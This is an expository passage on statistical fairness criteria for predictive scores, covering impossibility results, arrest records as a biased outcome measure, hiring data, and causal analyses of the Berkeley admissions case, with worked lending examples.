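A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, so a lender can move closer to fairness by improving its predictions. Hardt and colleagues argued that this gives lenders the right incentive. A lender that maximises profit without a fairness constraint may not bother to learn which members of a small group are creditworthy, so creditworthy people in that group may be denied loans. Under equal opportunity, the lender must approve the same share of creditworthy borrowers in every group, so poor predictions reduce its own profit.

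Their method changes how the lender uses the score without changing the trained model. For each group, the lender plots an ROC curve, which shows the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender picks one threshold per group so that the true positive rates match.

Equalized odds is harder to reach because both rates must match, and the groups' curves may not meet at any useful point. If they don't, the lender has to randomize some decisions in the group it predicts better. Suppose it approves 90% of repayers and 10% of non-repayers in group 0, but 70% and 30% in group 1. In group 0, it can approve a random 75% of the people it expects to repay and a random 25% of those it expects to default. It then approves 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of repayers and 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30% of non-repayers,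 as in group 1.

In this step, the lender discards information about group 0 without helping anyone in group 1. It will do better only if it finds a way to predict repayment in group 1. The method also requires the lender to use each applicant's group when making a decision, which Kamiran and Calders had avoided because it might be illegal.

Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, for people recorded as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. A person counted as defaulting if they left at least one debt unpaid for 90 days or more during the following 18 to 24 months. The researchers imagined a lender that profits from lending to applicants with more than an 82% chance of avoiding default. That is roughly the rate at a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans. Such a lender loses about 4.6 times (82/18) as much by lending to a defaulter as by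 refusing someone who would have repaid.

| Policy | Rule for setting thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | The most profitable threshold for each race | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Same approval rate among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Same approval rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
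| Demographic parity | Same approval rate overall | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, the race-blind policy made Black people much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed this gap. The scores predicted default most accurately for white people. Equalized odds prevented the lender from using that extra accuracy, so it cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity did. It also made loans slightly harder to get for people of every race who would not default.

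The study shows how the criteria differ, but its figures are not estimates of what a real lender would lose. Hardt and colleagues counted default on any account because it made the differences clearer. An 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account corresponds to only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan.

### Why error rates and predictive values conflict

The lender from the first section satisfies equalized odds but fails predictive parity. In group 0, 480 of the 560 people it approves would repay (86%), compared with 320 of 440 in group 1 (73%). Among the people it refuses, 27% in group 0 and 14% in group 1 would have repaid.

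Chouldechova derived the reason from the definitions. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. As shares of the whole group, true positives are TPR × p and false positives are FPR × (1 − p). Among people with a positive prediction, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

FPR × (1 − p) = TPR × p × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing by 1 − p gives

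FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For the lender, group 0 gives 1.5 × (80/480) × 0.8 = 0.2, and group 1 gives 0.667 × (120/320) × 0.8 = 0.2. The first factor is larger in group 0, so the second must be smaller for the error rates to match. In general, if two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate unless the predictor makes no false positives.

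The lender could satisfy predictive parity by raising the PPV in group 1 to 86%. If it still approves 80% of repayers there, it has to cut its approvals of non-repayers from 120 to about 53, which requires better predictions. Alternatively, it could lower the PPV in group 0 to 73% by approving 180 non-repayers there instead of 80. This doesn't require better predictions, but it adds 100 bad loans and helps nobody in group 1.

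Chouldechova did the same calculation for COMPAS. Giving Black defendants the same false positive rate and PPV as white defendants would mean rating about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend as low risk, compared with 28% in ProPublica's data. Chouldechova therefore thought it might sometimes be better to let predictive values differ and equalise both error rates, for example by using a different cut-off for each group.

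The identity also explains why a mistake in ProPublica's data affected one side's measure more than the other's. ProPublica dropped people whom it could not follow for two years, unless they had already been arrested again. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that correcting this lowers the overall rate of reoffending (the base rate) from 45.1% to 36.2% but hardly changes the error rates, so the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica reported remains. With the original error rates and the lower base rate, the overall PPV falls from 61% to about 52%.

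### The theorem for scores, and its exceptions

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with score r, a share r have a positive outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups.
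- Balance for the negative class: people with a negative outcome have the same average score in both groups.

No score can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people with positive outcomes and x the average score of people with negative outcomes. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. For the lender's two groups this gives

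0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6

0.4y + 0.6x = 0.4

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. Giving everyone the base rate as a score would then meet all three conditions, although it would not help the lender choose between applicants.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so replacing the algorithm with human judges would not avoid the conflict.

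Many fairness criteria compare the average of some function of people's features, such as the approval decision, between two groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that if the groups' features have different distributions, no finite list of such comparisons, however long, can detect every difference, even when the base rates are equal. For example, an auditor may find equal approval rates at score cut-offs of 600, 650 and 700 and still miss a gap at 620.

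The proof represents each group's distribution as a vector, usually with infinitely many dimensions. Let δ be the difference between the two vectors. Each criterion is also a vector, v, and the gap it measures is the dot product v · δ. A model can satisfy every criterion on a finite list even when δ is not zero, because the criteria may all be at right angles to δ. A criterion that points along δ would then have a nonzero gap.

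The theorem shows that no finite list of criteria of this kind can prove that two groups have the same distribution. It doesn't prove that the remaining difference is unfair, because the extra criterion may compare a complicated mixture of features that nobody has a reason to care about.

Matsui Smola and Smola then considered complete, infinite lists for scores, and recovered the earlier impossibility results. If base rates differ, a score that satisfies both equalized odds and demographic parity at every threshold contains no information about the outcome. Only a perfect predictor satisfies both equalized odds and calibration, and no score satisfies both calibration and demographic parity. They also calculated how much accuracy is possible when the criteria hold only approximately. For a yes-or-no decision,

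|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p₀ − p₁|

where ε is the gap in approval rates, ρ is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and p₀ and p₁ are the base rates. The lender has ε = 0.12 and ρ = 0, so the limit is 0.12/0.2 = 0.6, which is exactly its 0.8 − 0.2. If it wanted to halve the approval gap and keep its error rates equal across groups, the difference between its true and false positive rates could be at most 0.3.

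### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration all compare predictions with the recorded outcome. A predictor that always matches the record satisfies all three, so they can detect unfairness only in a predictor's errors. Such unfairness usually comes from having too little data about a minority or from using features that predict its outcomes poorly. None of the three criteria accounts for why base rates differ, even if one group repays fewer loans because it has been excluded from well-paid work.

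Equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration are also measured against recorded outcomes, which can be wrong. In the COMPAS data, the outcome is a new arrest, but judges want to know about new crimes. Suppose courts release 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 400 in each commit another crime. Police arrest 200 of the offenders in group 0 and 320 in group 1, where they patrol more heavily, and never arrest the wrong person. A tool that predicts these arrests perfectly has no errors in the data for either group, so it satisfies all three criteria. Yet it labels 80% of offenders in group 1 as higher risk and only 50% of offenders in group 0.

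Arrest records can also make equal error rates look unequal. Suppose a second tool labels 70% of offenders and 20% of non-offenders as higher risk in both groups, and the label does not affect who gets caught. An auditor who has only arrest records will calculate false positive rates of 33% in group 0 and 26% in group 1, and predictive values of 35% and 56%. The auditor will conclude that the tool is biased against group 0.

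Hardt and colleagues warned that outcome data can be unreliable or biased, and saw their criteria as a way to find possible problems, not as proof of fairness. Chouldechova noted that US police had solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the latest statistics then available, which means that many defendants with no new arrest may have reoffended.

The direction of the error depends on the crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite survey data in which Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) also describes arrests for minor crimes as a poor measure, and notes that many risk tools still count them.

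For violent crime, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) found a gap in the other direction. It covered about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. Police arrested 56% of white offenders and 42% of Black offenders. The gap was large for robbery (36% against 19%) and small for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%).

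Much of it came from differences between places. In Memphis, 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, and 26% of these cases led to an arrest. In Nashville, 57% of the offenders were Black, and 54% of cases led to an arrest. Within each city, arrest rates for the two races were similar. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Their data omit unreported crimes and can't be used to identify wrongful arrests, but they show that arrest is not a neutral measure even when a risk score is restricted to violent crime.

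Arrests can distort the inputs to a risk score as well as the outcome it predicts. The risk tools examined in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) all use a person's arrest history as a feature. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) describes a similar problem with neighbourhood. Someone who lives in a heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again, but not necessarily more likely to commit a crime. In the paper's simulations, adding such information always improved predictions of arrest but sometimes worsened predictions of crime.

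Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that critics have overstated the drawbacks of fairness constraints on tools such as COMPAS, because a model that gets worse at predicting arrests may not get worse at predicting violent crime. That may be right, but the COMPAS data cannot confirm it, because they do not record crimes that led to no arrest.

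## 2016: why identical statistics can hide different injustices

Observational criteria can miss what is unfair about a score, even with perfect records of who repays. In the paper that proposed equalized odds, Hardt and colleagues described two scores that seem to call for different judgements, and proved that no test based only on group, outcome and score can distinguish them. They called such tests oblivious because the tests ignore what the features mean and how the score uses them.

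### Two scores with the same numbers

In the first scenario, group membership affects whether people repay, which in turn affects a feature such as their financial activity. The lender also has a feature, such as the languages spoken at home, that reveals group but adds nothing else about repayment. The most accurate score combines financial activity with group, so two people with the same financial record can get different scores. Hardt and colleagues thought this looked like profiling. They considered the intuitively fair score to be the one that used financial activity alone.

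In the second scenario, group membership affects wealth, and the chance of repaying depends only on wealth. The most accurate score is wealth itself. This score does not use group membership directly, and Hardt and colleagues did not find it directly discriminatory.

With X₁ for language, X₂ for financial activity and X₃ for wealth, the causal graphs are:

First: X₁ ← A → Y → X₂

Second: A → X₃ → Y

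The arrow from Y to X₂ makes sense only if Y stands for something like a lasting habit of paying debts, because a repayment next year cannot change this year's records. Hunter and Schmidt had made the same objection to Darlington's third criterion.

To make the numbers match, Hardt and colleagues gave A and Y the values 1 and −1, made the groups equal in size, and chose the following distributions, where exp(z) means e to the power z.

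- In the first scenario, the odds of repayment in group a (the chance of repaying divided by the chance of not repaying) are exp(2a). This means that 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 repay. X₂ is Y plus random noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best score is R = A + X₂.
- In the second, wealth in group a is a mixture of two such bell curves, centred on a + 1 and a − 1. The higher curve accounts for 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1. Someone with wealth x has odds of repayment of exp(2x). The best score is R = X₃.

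Consider a person in group a whose score in the first scenario is x. Their financial activity must be x − a. By Bayes' rule, their odds of repaying are the group's odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common this level of activity is among repayers than among non-repayers. Activity is centred on 1 for repayers and −1 for non-repayers, so the ratio is

exp(−(x − a − 1)²/2) / exp(−(x − a + 1)²/2) = exp(2(x − a))

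and the person's odds are

exp(2a) × exp(2(x − a)) = exp(2x)

Group has cancelled out, so once the lender knows the score, also knowing the group doesn't improve its prediction of repayment. The same is true in the second scenario. For example, a score of 0.5 can belong to someone in group 1 with activity of −0.5 or someone in group −1 with activity of 1.5. The first person has a weak record but is in the group with better odds of repaying, while the second has a strong record but is in the group with worse odds. Both have a 73% chance of repaying. In the second scenario, anyone with wealth of 0.5 also has a 73% chance.

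The scores also have the same distribution within each group. In the first scenario, R is a + Y plus noise, so it is centred on a + 1 for repayers and a − 1 for non-repayers. Wealth in the second scenario follows the same mixture. The group sizes match as well, so every combination of group, score and outcome is equally common in both scenarios. The two scores therefore satisfy exactly the same observational criteria.

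Both scores are calibrated, in the first scenario because the score profiles people by group. Both also fail equalized odds. If the lender approves everyone with a score above 0, meaning those more likely than not to repay, it approves 98% of repayers in group 1 and 50% of repayers in group −1.

Subtracting A from the score satisfies equalized odds in both scenarios. In the first, this removes group from the score and leaves financial activity, while in the second it adds group to a score that had not used it. In the second scenario, a lender that approves everyone with a corrected score above 0 requires wealth above 1 from members of group 1 and above −1 from members of group −1. People exactly at those cut-offs have an 88% and a 12% chance of repaying, respectively.

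Hardt and colleagues called this "corrective discrimination" and thought it could be reasonable. Wealth predicts repayment imperfectly, and it is more strongly correlated with group (0.83) than repayment is (0.76). The correction makes the lender bear the cost of that uncertainty. In *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019), however, Baer, Gilbert and Wells concluded from their own graphs that equalized odds and related criteria are "ultimately misleading".

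Giving an auditor all the features would not help much. In either scenario, the features could be laid out in a spreadsheet with columns for group (A), R − A and R, where R is always the sum of the other two. The figures would be identical whether R was a measurement of wealth or financial activity with a bonus or penalty added for group.

An auditor who knows what the columns mean can tell the scenarios apart. An experiment can also distinguish them, because giving people money would make them more likely to repay in the second scenario, while changing the entry for financial activity would not affect repayment in the first. Kilbertus and colleagues restated the problem in causal terms in 2017.

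### Three histories of the lending table

The lender from the first section approves 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both groups. In group 0, 600 people count as repayers, and in group 1, 400 do. Suppose the lender uses records of how applicants handled their other debts to determine who repays, so it has an outcome even for people it refused.

Each person also has one yes-or-no feature. In group 0, 750 people have a 1 and 250 have a 0, while in group 1, 250 have a 1 and 750 have a 0. According to the records, 70% of the people with a 1 and 30% of the people with a 0 repaid in both groups. This gives 525 + 75 = 600 repayers in group 0 and 175 + 225 = 400 in group 1, as in the table. At least three histories could produce these figures.

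| What the feature records | Would really repay, groups 0 and 1 | Approved among them |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the applicant has savings | 600 and 400 | 80% and 80% |
| Which of two agencies kept the records | 700 and 700 | 71% and 54% |
| Whether the loan is for home repairs or a new restaurant | 600 and 400 | 80% and 80% |

In the first history, employers and banks kept group 1 out of well-paid jobs and home ownership for decades. Most of its members have no savings, so a broken boiler or a lost job can make them miss payments. The records are accurate, so better data will not close the gap. If the lender simply approves more people without savings, more of them will default, and a default can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal. The lender could offer smaller loans, let people pause payments after a setback, or choose to accept some losses, but it cannot undo the exclusion by itself.

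In the second case, 70% of people repay, but the agency that handles most of group 1 fails to record four out of every seven repayments. The lender turns away good customers in both groups, but many more in group 1. It should correct the agency's records or stop using them, which would be fairer and more profitable.

In the third history, nobody has wronged the members of group 1, but they more often want to open restaurants, and new restaurants often fail. The lender can treat applicants with the same plans alike and leave the gap in approvals as it is, but it would need to be sure that this history is the true one. If people in group 1 open restaurants because nobody will hire them, the third history becomes a version of the first.

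### How discrimination gets into hiring data

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) examined how Title VII, the US law against employment discrimination, applies to hiring by data mining. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), they explained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission how each step of the process can disadvantage a protected group, usually unintentionally.

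The employer first has to decide how to measure a "good employee". Reasonable people will disagree about this, and each choice can affect groups differently. A program then learns from examples, which may reflect past prejudice. If an employer has consistently rejected applicants from women's colleges or historically Black colleges, the program can learn to reject them too. The examples may also be unrepresentative. If they include only a few successful older employees, whose backgrounds differ from those of their younger colleagues, the program will probably learn to value the younger employees' backgrounds.

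Another problem is a lack of detail. An employer that relies on the reputation of an applicant's university will overlook capable people who attended less prestigious ones, and members of some protected groups attend prestigious universities less often. More detailed information would help, but it costs money, while the name of a university is free.

Proxies can lead to discrimination even when the predictions are good. Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would soon quit, found that distance from home to work was one of its best predictors. It stopped using distance because racial and ethnic groups often live in different neighbourhoods, but other companies kept using it. Employers could also choose proxies deliberately to hide prejudice. Barocas and Selbst worried less about this, since intentional discrimination is already hard to prove and employers would gain little from such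 an elaborate way of hiding it.

Barocas and Selbst sorted these problems into models that are "not good enough" and models that are "too good". The agency's bad records would lead to a model of the first kind, which better data could in principle repair. In practice, a model trained on biased records usually does well on standard tests, because the employer can test it only against the same records. They added that there is often no obvious way to remove past discrimination from historical data.

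A model that uses savings or distance from work can be unfair because it accurately predicts the results of an unequal society. US law handles this case badly, because accurately predicting job performance may be enough to show that a procedure is job-related.

Some cases do not fit clearly into either group. Barocas and Selbst mention hostile workplaces where some employees perform worse because of how colleagues treat them. Their performance ratings are accurate, but the employer caused the difference. It could offer more training or make the workplace more welcoming, which might make the old predictions wrong.

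### What the data measure

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) formalized this gap between people and their records by describing decision-making with three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities that should matter for the decision, such as an applicant's knowledge of the job. The observed space contains what someone can measure, such as years of experience, and the decision space contains the results. Each space has its own measure of distance between people, as in Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness.

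Since nobody can see the construct space, a fairness guarantee needs an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues named two. "What you see is what you get" means that measurement hardly changes the distances between people. For every pair p and q,

|construct distance between p and q − observed distance between p and q| ≤ ε

for some small ε. "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space, so that the earthmover distance between them is below ε. It allows individuals to differ as much as they like.

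If the first assumption holds, treating people with similar records similarly is enough for individual fairness. For example, if measurement changes any distance by at most 0.05 and the decision rule changes it by at most another 0.05, two applicants who are really 0.1 apart get decisions at most 0.2 apart. If the groups really are equal, a rule that gives them similar results overall avoids discrimination, which Friedler and colleagues define as distorting the distances between groups much more than the distances within them.

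Each rule can do harm when its assumption is wrong. If a test understates one group's ability, a rule that treats applicants with similar scores alike carries the error into decisions about everyone in that group. If the groups really differ in preparation, requiring equal admission rates means rejecting some applicants from one group while admitting less-prepared applicants from the other.

"We're all equal" also has a moral reading. The groups may really differ now because of things outside people's control, such as the quality of their local schools, and the decision-maker may think such differences should not count. Friedler and colleagues give the example of a college that could judge applicants by their abilities at the time of admission or their potential at birth. In the savings history, the records correctly show who can repay today, so a lender focused on present ability can use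 them as they are. A lender that wants to ignore the effects of past exclusion could look at the same records and adopt "we're all equal". The mathematics is the same for both readings, but only the factual one implies that the records are wrong.

### Which definitions fit which assumption

Friedler and colleagues placed individual fairness under "what you see is what you get", because without that assumption nobody knows the true distances between people. This is slightly unfair to Dwork and colleagues, who let a regulator correct the distances for unequal schooling, though Friedler and colleagues allowed an exception if someone supplies the link between constructs and observations. They placed methods that try to close the gap in positive decisions between groups under "we're all equal". These include Calders and Verwer's method and the feature repair that Friedler and colleagues had developed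 with Feldman. Zemel and colleagues' fair representations fall in between, since they aim for both individual and group fairness.

Among the early approaches to test fairness, Cleary's and Cole's definitions fit "what you see is what you get", and race-norming fits "we're all equal".

In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) extended the comparison to error rates. They wrote Y′ for the true quality and Y for the recorded outcome, so "we're all equal" becomes Y′ ⊥ A and "what you see is what you get" becomes Y′ = Y. They objected to disparity amplification, where decisions differ more between groups than Y′ does.

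If the groups are equal in Y′, any gap in decisions is an amplification, so the lender has to meet demographic parity. If the records are correct, equalized odds is enough to prevent it. When error rates match, the arithmetic from the first section gives

gap in approvals = |true positive rate − false positive rate| × gap in base rates

which can never exceed the gap in base rates. For the lender it is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 points, against a gap in repayment of 20. The wealth score in Hardt and colleagues' second scenario does amplify the difference. With a cut-off of 0, it approves 92% of group 1 and 8% of group −1, although 88% and 12% repay.

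Predictive parity gives no such protection. Suppose the lender approved 90% of group 0 and 10% of group 1, and that in each group 62.5% of those approved and 37.5% of those refused would repay. These decisions would satisfy predictive parity, and the base rates would still be 60% and 40%, but a 20-point gap in repayment would have become an 80-point gap in approvals. Yeom and Tschantz took this as a reason to prefer equalized odds when the two conflict.

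They did not expect either assumption to hold exactly in practice, so they added a family of intermediate ones, with a parameter for how biased the records are against a group. The lender needs to know how much of the 20-point gap in recorded repayment is real. If bad records account for more than 8 points, the real gap is smaller than the 12-point gap in approvals, and the lender is amplifying it. To find out, the lender would need evidence from outside the table, which it could get, for instance, by checking a sample of the recorded defaults against bank statements.

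## 1975 to 2019: which causal paths from group to decision are acceptable?

With better records, a lender can work out how much of a gap in repayment between groups is real, but not whether the reasons for the gap should count against anyone. Around 2015, computer scientists began to divide gaps between groups by the causal paths that produced them, and to call only some of those paths unfair. Many explained the idea with the same study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley.

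### Berkeley, fall 1973

Berkeley considered 12,763 complete applications for graduate study in fall 1973, 8,442 from men and 4,321 from women. It admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) calculated that this was 277 fewer women than Berkeley would have admitted if it had accepted both sexes at the same rate.

Each department chose its own students, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could test, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a total shortfall of 26 women, while six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, a total shortfall of 64 men.

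The shortfall in women admitted resulted from where women applied. They made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and departments with many female applicants tended to be harder to get into. Bickel and colleagues therefore calculated how many women each department would have admitted if it had accepted them at its overall rate. The total was 1,433, and the departments had admitted 1,493, or 60 more. In the four previous years, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

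This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference in the combined figures disappears or reverses within the subgroups. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a textbook chapter by Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), gives figures for the six largest departments, which had 2,691 male and 1,835 female applicants.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Share of the men who applied there | Share of the women who applied there |
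|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 31% | 6% |
| B | 63% | 68% | 21% | 1% |
| C | 37% | 34% | 12% | 32% |
| D | 33% | 35% | 15% | 20% |
| E | 28% | 24% | 7% | 21% |
| F | 6% | 7% | 14% | 19% |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while 93% of the women applied to the other four. According to The Refsmmat Report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016), the story in many textbooks that someone sued the university over its figures is an urban legend.

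Bickel and colleagues concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against women applicants. They assumed, but could not check, that the men and women applying to each department were equally well qualified.

### Direct and indirect effects

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, read the Berkeley study as a question about one arrow. Sex can influence admission directly, or it can influence the choice of department, which then influences admission:

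sex → department → admission, and also sex → admission

Pearl imagined that every woman kept her choice of department but wrote "male" on the application form. If her chance of admission would change, sex has a direct effect on admission. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, compare this with a US appeals court's description of employment discrimination. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same".

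To define the effects, let M be the mediator, here the department. Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome a person would have if their group were a but M took the value it would have had under group a′. Y(a) is the outcome when both follow from group a. Then

natural direct effect = average of Y(a, M(a′)) − average of Y(a′)

natural indirect effect = average of Y(a) − average of Y(a, M(a′))

Adding the two cancels the middle term and leaves the total effect of group on the outcome. If a′ is "woman" and a is "man", the middle term is the admission rate women would have if they applied where they do now but departments treated them as men.

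Nobody can observe that rate, but anyone can calculate it from ordinary records if no hidden factor influences any two of sex, department and admission. The direct effect is then

Σ_d [P(admitted | man, d) − P(admitted | woman, d)] × P(d | woman)

which takes the gap within each department d and weights it by the share of women who applied there.

Bickel and colleagues invented two departments, machismatics and social warfare, that show how this works.

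| | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machismatics | 400 | 200 (50%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Social warfare | 150 | 50 (33%) | 450 | 150 (33%) |
| Both | 550 | 250 (45.5%) | 650 | 250 (38.5%) |

If the departments treated the women as men, they would still admit 250 of them. The direct effect is therefore zero, and the whole gap of 7 percentage points is indirect.

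Now suppose machismatics admits 240 men instead of 200. The overall rate for men rises to 52.7%, and the gap to 14.3 points. If machismatics admitted women at the same rate as men, it would admit 120 of them instead of 100, and the overall rate for women would rise from 38.5% to 41.5%. The direct effect is now 3.1 points, and the other 11.2 points come from the choice of department.

The natural direct effect is an average, so discrimination against women in one department can cancel out discrimination against men in another. If machismatics favoured men by 22.5 points and social warfare favoured women by 10 points, machismatics would admit 45 fewer women because of bias and social warfare would admit 45 more, so the direct effect would be zero. Pearl also described a controlled direct effect, which avoids this problem by assigning everyone to one department at a time and comparing men with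 women there.

The result also depends on whose department choices the calculation keeps. If the six Berkeley departments had admitted women at the rates for men, about 30% of women would have been admitted, the same as the actual figure. If they had admitted men at the rates for women, about 51% of men would have been admitted instead of 45%. Most of this difference comes from department A, where women had a 20-point advantage but only 6% of women applied there. The direct effect of sex was therefore almost zero for women as a group, but it lowered the admission rate for men by about 7 points.

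### Hidden differences between applicants

Comparing male and female applicants within a department works only if they are alike in every other way that matters. The statistician William Kruskal objected that a hidden factor, such as the state an applicant lives in, could influence both the choice of department and the decision.

Suppose an engineering department admits 80% of highly skilled men and 40% of less skilled men, but only 60% of highly skilled women and 20% of less skilled women. Half of the men who apply are highly skilled, while schools have discouraged women so strongly that only highly skilled women apply. The department then admits 60% of applicants of each sex, and the direct effect of sex appears to be zero, although a woman's chance of admission is 20 percentage points lower than that of a man with the same skills.

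Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, allowed for hidden factors of this kind. They asked whether the data could still rule out a world in which sex has no direct effect. In such a world, each person assigned to department d would get a fixed result, admission or rejection, whatever their sex. The share of men, or of women, who apply to d and get in cannot be larger than the share of all people who would get in if assigned there. The same is true of rejections. Since everyone would be either admitted or rejected,

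max over s of P(d, admitted | s) + max over s of P(d, rejected | s) ≤ 1

where s is the applicant's sex. If the sum were above 1 for any department, sex would have to have a direct effect, given the researchers' other assumptions. The highest sum among the six large departments is only 0.32, in department C. Bhadane and colleagues concluded that the fairness of Berkeley's decisions is "undecidable" from these data.

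However, the test could not have found discrimination here. The sum for a department can never exceed the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who did. That limit is 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44 for department C and lower for the other five. Even if department C had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the data would have passed. The result therefore adds no evidence that the decisions were fair, and it gives reason to doubt that the published figures can clear Berkeley.

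### Paths in databases

Researchers looking for discrimination in databases had already tried to separate justified gaps from unjustified ones, as Žliobaitė and colleagues did with working hours. In 2015, Francesco Bonchi and colleagues applied causal networks to this task. They built a network from the records and used random walks, which follow its arrows at random, to detect several types of discrimination.

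Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, thought this kind of network was impractical for data with many attributes and values. They also found it unclear how the number of walks related to ordinary measures such as a difference in approval rates. They measured path-specific effects instead, which extend Pearl's direct and indirect effects to any chosen set of paths. Their example is a bank with three paths from race to its decision:

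- race → loan, which they called direct discrimination
- race → zip code → loan, which they called indirect discrimination, because it is redlining
- race → income → loan, which they called explainable, because a bank may reasonably refuse people with low incomes

To find the effect along the zip code path, the analyst changes race only where it influences zip code and leaves it unchanged everywhere else. If π is the chosen set of paths, the effect is

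P(approved | do(A = a) along π, do(A = a′) elsewhere) − P(approved | do(A = a′))

Zhang and colleagues counted any effect above 0.05 as discrimination, a threshold they took from British legislation of 1975. In the Adult census data, they treated marital status as an unjustified basis for differences in income. The effect of sex on having a high income was 0.025 along the direct path and 0.175 along paths through marital status. In Dutch census data, the direct effect of sex on occupation was 0.220, and the effect through marital status was 0.001. A measure of the overall gap would not show whether the effect was direct or ran through marital status.

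They then changed the probability of a high income, given its causes, as little as possible while bringing both effects below 0.05. A decision tree trained on the altered Adult data had an indirect effect of 0.042 and was 80.6% accurate. When they used Feldman and colleagues' feature repair instead, the tree was 81.4% accurate but had an indirect effect of 0.168.

These figures depend on a causal graph that a program built, mostly from the data, after the researchers reduced each attribute to two values. But some path-specific effects can't be calculated from observed data even when the graph is correct and complete. Suppose a bank may not hold an applicant's neighbourhood against them directly, but may consider their income, which depends partly on the neighbourhood's schools. To isolate the forbidden path, an analyst would have to know how the bank would treat someone who lived in one neighbourhood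 but had the income they would have earned if they had gone to school in another, which no record shows.

In such cases, Zhang and colleagues deleted arrows from the graph until they could calculate the effect. Nabi and Shpitser called this "redefining success", because correcting a model that no longer matches reality guarantees nothing about real decisions. They suggested collecting more data, calculating upper and lower limits for the effect, or restricting the effect along a larger set of paths that includes the unfair one. The last option works only if the effects along all those paths go in the same direction, because opposite effects could cancel out.

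### Resolving variables and proxies

Judging every path is tedious when a graph has many variables. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proposed labelling variables instead. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute A influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A prediction R shows unresolved discrimination if any path of arrows leads from A to R without passing through a resolving variable.

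In the Berkeley admissions example, if department choice is a resolving variable, only the direct arrow from sex to admission is a problem. If an analyst accepts no resolving variables, the group A may not influence the decision R at all, which is a causal counterpart of demographic parity. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, the criterion is a causal counterpart of equalized odds.

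Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no observational criterion can generally determine whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination, even after the analyst has chosen the resolving variables. The same is true of the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds.

The proof uses Hardt and colleagues' two lending scenarios, which produce identical data. Suppose one column always equals the score, and the analyst labels that column as resolving. In one scenario, the column is wealth, and group influences the score only through that column. In the other, the column repeats the sum of group and financial activity, and group influences the score without passing through the column. An observational criterion must therefore give the same result for both scenarios.

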